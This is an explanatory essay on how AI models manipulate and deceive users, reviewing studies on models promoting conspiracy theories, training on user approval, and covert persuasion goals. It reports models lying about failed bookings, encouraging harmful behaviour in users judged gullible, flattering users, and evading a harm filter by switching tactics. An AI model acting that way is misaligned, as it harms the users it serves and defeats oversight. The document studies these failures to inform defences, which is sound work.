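Open guilt trips like Janice's are a problem for the first step. Belohrad responds that influence this open is coercion rather than manipulation. Cohen answers with the example of drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to charm doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there and the charm still works, but it doesn't force them to prescribe the drug.

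Cohen's case against the second step is weaker. In one example, Nicole's neighbour Isaac has had a stroke and feels useless. She needs a shelf and could buy one, but she asks Isaac, who used to be proud of his carpentry, to make it. He believes she wants his help, when her real purpose is to help him. Cohen says she manipulates Isaac without deceiving him, because neighbours have no duty to reveal their motives. But Cohen also says she intentionally gave him a false belief, which is deception by the usual definition, even if her motive was kind. Similarly, a company might make its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. If it wants buyers to think the pills are stronger, it is trying to deceive them, even though, as Cohen points out, a colour can't be a lie.

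Cohen concludes that deception and manipulation overlap, but neither contains the other. This view fits all the examples, since Smith's lie is only deception, the open guilt trip and reply D are only manipulation, and the misleading truth is both. However, it doesn't give researchers a single category to study. If they need one, manipulation is the safer choice, because treating a blunt lie as manipulation does little harm, while looking only for deception would miss reply D.

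### Whether manipulation always plants something false

Someone who wants to keep deception as the main category can argue that reply D contains a falsehood that is easy to miss. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) compares definitions from medicine, politics and law, and finds that in all of them the manipulator uses "a form of deception or trickery".

The argument is strong in the case of reply D. The user asked about a fund, and by answering with the brother's house, the assistant falsely implied that the house was relevant. A user who moves the money out of shame has apparently accepted, at least for a moment, that being poorer than a brother is a reason to buy this fund. Other tactics seem to work the same way. People who feel hurried believe they have little time, and people who are too frightened overestimate the danger. If manipulation always leaves something false in the person's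 mind, then a good account of deception already covers it.

False urgency is the objector's best example. If the assistant falsely says that the fund closes to new investors tonight, it manipulates the user only if the user believes the claim.

But emotions don't always depend on beliefs. A visitor on the glass floor of a tall tower can be terrified while knowing that the glass will hold. Similarly, the user could think "his house has nothing to do with this fund" and still move the money to stop feeling ashamed. The user might even be right that moving it will bring relief.

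Pressure can manipulate someone without giving them a false belief. Cohen uses an example from Anne Barnhill in which your partner wants to go on a family camping trip and you don't. You have agreed that the two of you decide such things, but while you are discussing it your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. You know what your partner did and why, and you are not mistaken about your options.

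The objector could widen "something false" to include unsuitable emotions and weakness of will. But Noggle calls this wider category manipulation, and deception is only the part of it that concerns beliefs. The objector would keep the word "deception" but accept that deception is a kind of manipulation, rather than the reverse. Even the wider category would not easily cover the camping trip.

The objection therefore does not hold for all manipulation, though it could still be right about most harmful manipulation. Experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

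### Promoting conspiracy theories with and without lies

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. A separate check found that 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments were false.

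The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth tested newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the models' supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

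| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

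GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, lowering belief by 14 points.

Participants were poor judges of which model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for it.

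After each conversation that promoted a theory, participants learned that the AI had probably misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after talking to the standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so these results don't show how long a correction lasts.

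The study partly supports the objector. Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. So much harmful influence depends on falsehood, and developers can prevent much of it by making models tell the truth.

Part of that reduction came from the model not arguing for the theory. This happened in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory accurately, often because it started by presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. That figure may be too high, because the model may have argued more often for theories that had more suggestive facts behind them.

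Even without the accuracy instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims for the theories were true. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out the context, or placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Among the three newer models that complied, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of false claims and raised belief the most. This comparison gives no sign that models persuade more by lying more, though the models differ in many other ways.

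None of this settles whether manipulation can work without deception. Paltering is a form of deception, so the objector can attribute the remaining effect to deception too. Almost every model in the study was defending a false conclusion, so the participants it persuaded ended up with a false belief. The design could not produce a case like reply D, in which all the user's beliefs may be true and the advice may even be good. To test for that, researchers would have to measure decisions and look at tactics such as shame. Akbulut and colleagues did find manipulative cues from a model they had told not to deceive. Telling a model to be accurate would not change reply D, because that reply is already accurate.

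Manipulation is also harder to correct when it involves no false statements. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out that misinformation has a fairly clear remedy, such as the right facts or a better source, but people who learn that an AI is manipulating them have no established way to respond. A more accurate account of the brother can't help someone who has just read reply D.

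Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies during the conversation, highlights the wording and explains what hidden incentive it may serve. In an early trial, one participant said the labels clarified a sense that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". In the main experiment, 488 people asked a model with a harmful hidden objective for advice, and the beliefs of those who had DISARM moved 78 per cent less towards that objective.

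DISARM's results are good evidence that people can resist manipulation without a list of corrected facts. They are weaker evidence that naming tactics helps, because DISARM also exposed the hidden incentive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, just showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect.

### What fact-checking and lie detection would catch

A fact-checker compares a reply with the facts, while a lie detector for a language model would compare it with what the model itself represents as true. Researchers try to read this from the model's internal activity, using methods that Shi, Zhang and colleagues describe as promising but imperfect. The table assumes that both tools work perfectly.

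| Reply | Fact-checker | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| A: fees, average return and bad year | Passes it | Passes it |
| B: wrong return, in good faith | Catches it | Misses it |
| C: wrong return, knowingly | Catches it | Catches it |
| D: the richer brother | Misses it | Misses it |
| Misleading truth: up 30 per cent last year | Misses it | Misses it |
| Flattery: a rare instinct for investing | Probably misses it | Catches it if the model represents the praise as false |
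| D with an honest mistake about the house | Catches the mistake only | Misses it |

The fact-checker finds the wrong figures in replies B and C, and the lie detector shows that only the one in C is a lie. A developer needs to know this because an up-to-date fact sheet would fix reply B but would not stop reply C. The lie detector can also catch insincere flattery that nobody can check by looking it up, such as a claim that the user has a rare instinct for investing.

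If the assistant corrected the mistake about the brother's house, it would not help the user much, because the brother would still be younger and richer, with a car worth more than the user's savings.

Existing tests of AI deception concentrate on errors that a fact-checker can find. Shi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that all 50 test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. They recommend pairing each factual test with another that checks whether the model gave all the relevant facts and framed them fairly.

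A test for omissions would catch the claim about last year's 30 per cent rise, because the claim leaves out the average return and the bad year. The test could still pass a longer version of reply D that fully disclosed the fees, the average return and the bad year, then brought up the brother.

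## How training on human approval can teach manipulation

Reply D would pass both a perfect fact-checker and a perfect lie detector, so neither would stop a training process from rewarding it. Training on thumbs-ups can reward it even if no one intends that, as in the earlier example of the investment assistant.

### Two ways to earn a good rating

Reinforcement learning on ratings runs in a loop. The model writes several replies to a message, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each reply gets a rating, and the algorithm makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same steps for ChatGPT.

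Suppose that at first, by chance, one reply in a thousand mentions the richer brother. Raters approve of these replies slightly more than the rest, so each round of training raises their odds by half. After 17 rounds, about half of all replies will mention him.

A user may rate a reply more highly because it is more useful, or because it leaves them relieved, flattered or wrongly convinced that a problem has gone away. The training algorithm receives only the rating, so it reinforces both kinds of reply. Reward models have the same problem because people's preference labels don't separate a reply's quality from its bias, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee point out in *Alignment Tampering* (2026).

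Useful replies also earn approval, and many users would resent being compared with their brother, so training on approval doesn't always favor manipulation. What the model learns depends on who gives the ratings and how much it can infer about them.

### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram helps to locate the problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node (drawn as a square) is what the system chooses, a utility node (a diamond) is what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes (circles) are everything else relevant. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it chooses.

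A simple diagram for an assistant trained on thumbs-ups has these arrows:

```
○ user's message  →  □ reply
□ reply           →  ◇ rating
□ reply           →  ○ user's state of mind  →  ◇ rating
```

On the second line, the user judges the reply as they would have anyway, but on the third, the reply changes the user before they judge it.

The system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind if it can affect its reward by changing that state. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains this as having both the ability and a motive to influence something. The exact test uses an imaginary swap. Take the reply that earns the best rating, and ask how users would rate the same reply if they were in the state of mind that a different reply would have produced. If *U* is the rating, *X* the state of mind and *X_d* the state of mind that some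 alternative reply *d* would cause, the incentive exists when

E[*U* given *X_d*] ≠ E[*U*]

for some *d*, whichever of the best replies the system chooses. The left-hand side changes only the user's state of mind and leaves the reply alone.

Suppose reply D does best, with a thumbs-up from 70 per cent of users. If the same people read it in the calmer mood that reply A leaves them in, only 40 per cent would approve. Much of reply D's approval therefore comes from its effect on their mood, and the system has an instrumental control incentive on that mood.

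Developers can also do a quick check without numbers. If no path of arrows leads from the decision, through the state of mind, to the utility, they can rule the incentive out.

A good maths lesson passes the same test, because it earns approval by changing what the pupil understands, and the pupil would rate it lower if they were still confused. So an instrumental control incentive shows where influence is rewarded, but not whether that influence is manipulation. To tell teaching from manipulation, the analyst would have to draw separate nodes for understanding and shame, then work out which one a given reply acts on.

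Everitt and colleagues use the example of a recommender that picks posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but not to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to do this, first polarising users with its recommendations and then catering to the views it had created.

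One possible fix is to have the system maximise the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user, which no recommendation can change, instead of real clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that whether this works depends on how the model was built. If developers trained it to predict clicks from past data, those data already reflect how people react to being influenced, and a system that maximises the predictions may still adapt to those reactions. The same concern applies to chat assistants. A reward model that learned from users whom reply D had shamed into approval will keep predicting approval for reply D, even when no user is present.

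### When only a few users are gameable

Most people may not respond well to manipulation. A user is "gameable" if harmful tactics can get them to give positive feedback. For example, a manipulative reply might raise the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.4 with gameable users and lower it by 0.2 with everyone else. These numbers are invented, but many others would lead to the same conclusion.

Let *g* be the share of users who are gameable. If the model manipulates everyone, the average change in approval per conversation is

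0.4*g* − 0.2(1 − *g*) = 0.6*g* − 0.2

which is positive only if *g* is more than a third. If the model manipulates only the gameable users and treats the rest honestly, the average change is 0.4*g*, which is positive however small *g* is.

| Share of gameable users | Manipulating everyone | Manipulating only gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.188 | +0.008 |
| 20% | −0.080 | +0.080 |
| 50% | +0.100 | +0.200 |

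When 2 per cent of users are gameable, the gain is eight extra thumbs-ups per thousand conversations, which a company watching its average approval rate would barely notice. In conversations with those users, though, the advantage is still 0.4, so training gets a strong signal from them.

The model doesn't need to recognise these users perfectly. Manipulation increases its reward as long as more than a third of the people it singles out really are gameable, though the gain shrinks as accuracy falls. If 2 per cent of users are gameable and the model spots all of them, it can wrongly single out about 4 per cent of the others and still get more reward than it would by leaving everyone alone.

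### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, tested whether training produces this strategy. In 2024, the researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which then rated its replies. The researchers kept the conversations with especially high or low ratings and trained the model to respond more as it had in the high-rated ones and less as it had in the low-rated ones. They repeated the process with the new model until its ratings stopped rising.

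They built about 128,000 opening situations of four types. In the first version, every simulated user was gameable.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for the temptation | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to put the user off booking |
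| Advice on an action: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good mood after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions: a user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds, and they grew more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the training method could find new tactics only through random variation, and the tactics that were rewarded were often the ones that safety training had taught the model to avoid.

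Not all of this is manipulation. Agreeing with a political opinion is sycophancy, and claiming that a failed booking worked is a lie. The advice to try something harmful works mainly by leaving out facts, which is manipulative here because those facts matter and the user has asked for help in deciding. The closest example to reply D comes from the booking task, where the model sometimes responded to a tool failure with "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The weather may well have been bad, but the model mentioned it only after the tool failed, when getting the user to give up on the trip became useful.

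#### Targeting 2 per cent

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by mixing gameable users with others who preferred honest advice. The two groups rated replies differently, and a few background details in their descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and still gave sensible advice to everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users got smaller. In one comparison, the researchers gave the trained model two users who differed only in these character traits, and it encouraged the gameable one and cautioned the other. The result also held when the descriptions never called the gameable users gullible, so the particular clue didn't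 matter much.

This is stronger evidence of manipulation than the first version, in which the model might just have learned to agree with people. Here it treated the same request differently depending on whether the user seemed easy to sway, which is quite close to the working definition of manipulation as exploiting a person's reasoning.

#### Repairs that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to add ordinary safety data, which teach a model to prefer harmless replies. Even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly.

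The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits did not add up when combined. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, a form of manipulation that the filter missed.

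This seems to happen for two reasons. In the booking and advice tasks, the filter often missed subtle harm. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that got through, and then produced worse replies than any it had trained on.

Standard tests missed most of the problem. The researchers ran two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and scores often barely changed after training, even when all users had been gameable. When 2 per cent were gameable, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data made some models score better than before, but they were still harmful in therapy conversations. A benchmark that never includes a gullible, dependent user can't trigger behaviour that the model shows only to such users. Having a language model read replies to the training prompts worked better for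 blatant cases, but only the developer has those prompts.

The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive users for their own supposed good. This reasoning is evidence of intent if it reflects how the model chose its words. But a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

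#### How far to trust it

The main weakness is that language models, following the researchers' instructions, simulated what a vulnerable person would approve of. The researchers themselves call the advice task unrealistic because its simulated users tend to have a good time after doing something harmful. But they argue that the results require only a small minority of real people to give feedback like this. That is a reasonable defence of the 2 per cent experiment, where only a small minority of the simulated users give such feedback, but a weaker defence of the first version.

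The models were also small by today's standards. The researchers saw harmful behaviour rise in Google's Gemma-2 models as well, including the largest, which has 27 billion weights. When they tried training on longer conversations of up to ten exchanges, the training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether slow manipulation over many messages would emerge in the same way.

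Ratings from paid annotators should be harder to game, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator and can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. But Williams and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of training taught models to deceive real annotators into believing that wrong answers were right, which shows that the basic mechanism doesn't depend on simulated users.

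### Competing for an audience

Sellers and politicians learn which messages work, though not from thumbs-up ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience members had written about their choice.

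GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages per task for problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
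| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

The paper's summary makes these changes sound larger. Its 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the summary doesn't mention that Llama's fell. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent rise is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024.

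El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by life story. Relative to the untrained models, populist rhetoric still rose by 19 per cent on average and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The findings on populist rhetoric and misrepresentation are therefore the ones to rely on, although Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while its sales hardly improved.

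El and Zou's study has one advantage over Williams and colleagues' experiment in that it included a test on real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and preferred the later one in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). That nearly matches the gain with the simulated audience, so at least in sales, descriptions that please simulated customers also seem to please real ones.

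The study is weak evidence of manipulation because most of its checks are for false claims, such as a pitch that calls a watch case silicone when the product description doesn't mention the material. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful, so the results do show that competition can reward falsehood. Populist rhetoric comes closer to manipulation, since a line about the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" is meant to arouse fear and anger. Whether it exploits voters' reasoning depends on whether the facts justify the fear, which GPT-4o did not check.

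### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally ran a version of this experiment on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

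The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault, because a model that has learned in training to win approval by flattering users will look like an improvement when users are asked whether they approve of it.

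OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. The episode therefore doesn't prove that training on thumbs-ups caused the problem, though such training would be expected to have this effect. OpenAI mainly describes flattery and excessive agreement. Fuelling a user's anger or urging an impulsive decision could well be manipulation, but the company published no figures on how often the model did this or what users did as a result.

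### What Claude's users approved of

A company can check its own records to see whether real users reward harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation may lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Another Claude model read the conversations in place of the researchers and graded how likely each one was to have such an effect.

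In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 showed a severe risk of false beliefs, and severe risks of the other two kinds were even rarer. In a typical example, a user suspected that relatives or government agents were watching them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" instead of questioning the idea.

The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of harm. But when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't their own, ratings were well below average. Many of these users expressed regret, for example over sending a former partner a message that Claude had drafted. When there were signs that users had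 taken on false beliefs, ratings were still above average, and these users generally hadn't realised that anything was wrong.

Users prefer such conversations at the time, but often not afterwards. This conclusion is tentative because people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

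Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest. Such a reward model seems to remove most of the pressure towards disempowering answers that raw thumbs-ups would create, but not to discourage those answers. That fits OpenAI's account, in which the trouble began when a thumbs-up signal weakened the influence of a broader reward signal.

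Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that users "are not being passively manipulated". They ask Claude what to do, or whether they are in the right, and accept the answer. This is fair for many of the conversations, because writing a message that somebody has asked for is not manipulation, even if they come to regret sending it. It is less convincing for the suspicious user, because a reply that confirms a distressed person's beliefs without giving any reason can still exploit their judgement, even if they asked for confirmation. The study didn't sort replies this way, however. It mostly documents flattery and people handing over their decisions, along with evidence that real users reward both.

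### Whose approval should count

The Claude ratings suggest asking people later as a remedy. A user who regrets sending a message would then give the thumbs-down they didn't give at the time. OpenAI proposed something similar after the GPT-4o episode, saying it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But asking later wouldn't help the users who now believe their relatives are spying on them, because they are still satisfied.

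*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difficulty is quite general. Standard training assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences, which a single reward function can represent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace that single function with a family of reward functions, *R_θ*, where *θ* stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change *θ* as well as the outside world. The same action may then be good according to one *θ* and bad according to another, and the mathematics doesn't determine which *θ* to follow.

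In the main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would currently rate being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. The sum of his ratings, as he gives them, is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. Any system that plans at least three rounds ahead to maximize this sum will therefore convert him.

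Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings should count, and each of them goes wrong somewhere.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, because he will enjoy it later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even sooner, since his first objection no longer counts |
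| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The person can never change their mind, even for good reasons |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people to improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their preferences to develop naturally | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
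| Myopic reward | The person's at the next moment only | The system shows clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become must prefer the result to having no system | Doing nothing may again be the only option left |

Developers usually train chat models on annotators' comparisons of replies. This resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such models flatter people and hide information.

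Initial reward can still lead a system to influence people's preferences, although it seems the safest rule because a system that ignores all later preferences should have no reason to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and it will convert him back if he recovers. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves this ambition changes his preferences, because he becomes a poet and hates being one.

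Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. YouTube tried training its recommender over longer periods, partly to avoid clickbait. Looking further ahead takes the later harm from clickbait into account but, as with Bob, also makes it worthwhile to change people even at some loss.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule to try to allow good influence. Of the policies that every version of the person prefers to having no system, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. The rule would permit a tutor whom the pupil is glad to have both before and after the lessons, but not a therapist whom the patient at first resents. In Bob's case, it doesn't let the system act at all.

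These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows exactly what each version of the person would want, whereas real developers have to estimate this from ratings. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because even without a theory of how to do it, people can help friends whose preferences change.

A friend can consider how the system changed Bob's mind, which all eight rules leave out. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can look desirable if we keep Bob's numbers and change the story. Suppose the system shows Bob evidence against one of his prejudices, and he hates the evidence at first but later values it. The ratings are the same as before, so the same policy maximises them. To tell this apart from turning him into a conspiracy theorist, somebody has to look at how the system influenced him,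 and whether it gave him reasons he could examine and reject.

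## How a model given only a goal comes to manipulate

An assistant can produce reply D even if its fine-tuning never rewarded anything like it. In an earlier example, a developer rewarded only balanced replies, and an investment firm then wrote a sales target into the system prompt. The assistant might mention the richer brother because it is imitating how people write when they have something to sell, or because it is pursuing the target and has found that shaming the user can help reach it.

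### Imitation and goal pursuit

Pre-training teaches a model to continue a passage the way such passages usually continue. A prompt with a sales target and a hesitant customer resembles the start of many sales conversations, and in some of those the seller invents a deadline or brings up a more successful relative. Fine-tuning on balanced replies makes that continuation less likely, but a prompt that looks enough like a sales script may bring it back. A model that manipulates by imitation needn't track whether its tactics work. It might warn that "places are filling up" only because sellers tend to write that at this point.

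A model that pursues the target behaves more like a chess program looking for a good move. It detects that the user is hesitating, searches for something that might end the hesitation, and mentions the brother because that seems more likely to work than another paragraph about fees. This can happen even if developers never rewarded manipulation. They reward models for completing many kinds of tasks, and a model that has learned to find whatever completes a task may do the same when the task depends on a person's decision.

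The two routes can combine when a model learns tactics from human text and uses them to reach a target, but they need different remedies. A developer could reduce imitation by removing sales scripts from the training data. That might not stop a model that pursues targets, because it could work out for itself that people act to escape shame. The developer would have to restrict the targets the model accepts or the means it uses.

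Some changes to the set-up should affect one kind of model and not the other.

| Change | A model that imitates | A model that pursues the target |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sales setting but remove the target | Still mentions the brother | Stops |
| Keep the target but say the user has already signed | Still mentions the brother | Stops |
| Attach a heavy penalty to mentioning the brother | Changes little | Stops once the penalty outweighs the gain |
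| Make available a tactic that works but that people rarely write about | Ignores it | Uses it |

These tests can't completely separate the routes, because human text is full of people pursuing goals. A model imitating a calculating salesman would stop mentioning the brother once the customer had signed, as the salesman would. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings to tell whether it was imitating the salesman or pursuing a goal of its own.

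### A covert goal with and without orders to manipulate

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed test of how a goal affects a model's behavior. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

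About a third of the participants then turned over cards containing short arguments, most or all of which favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, in which it argued for one side under one of the two system prompts described earlier. Both prompts gave the model a covert goal, but one told it to use manipulative cues and the other told it not to deceive.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also use some of their bonus payment to donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen strategy or pay for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

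Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between propensity, how often a model uses manipulative cues under given conditions, and efficacy, how far its replies change what people believe or do. To measure propensity, they applied the automated check described earlier to every reply in the policy conversations. At least one of the check's eight cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the prompt called for them, and in 8.8 per cent when the model had only the covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means unfairly blaming a group of outsiders.

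Roughly one reply in eleven contained a manipulative cue, although nobody had asked for any. This isn't the model's natural rate, because it was still instructed to win the participant over to one side. The participant didn't know about this instruction. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue, the prompt itself called for manipulation.

Comparing the same model with and without a goal shows how much the goal contributes. Akbulut and colleagues did this in simulated policy conversations, with another language model playing the participant. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when the prompt asked for them, 22.3 per cent when the model had only a covert goal, and 1.9 per cent when it was told only to help the participant decide.

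This is the best evidence that a goal can bring out manipulation. The model had the same training in each condition, and learning from manipulative text led to very little manipulation until the model was given a side to argue. But the result doesn't rule out imitation. Campaigners write differently from advisers, and a model given a side could copy how campaigners write without working out what would influence anyone. The rates probably don't carry over to real conversations, since under the covert goal the model produced more than twice as many cues with simulated participants as with real ones.

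### More cues without more effect

The next table shows how the cards and the two versions of the model affected participants, using percentages calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' counts. "Changed sides" applies to people who began by disagreeing with the position they were about to hear. "Became surer" applies to everyone else, and means moving at least half of the remaining distance towards that position's end of the scale.

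| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
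| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

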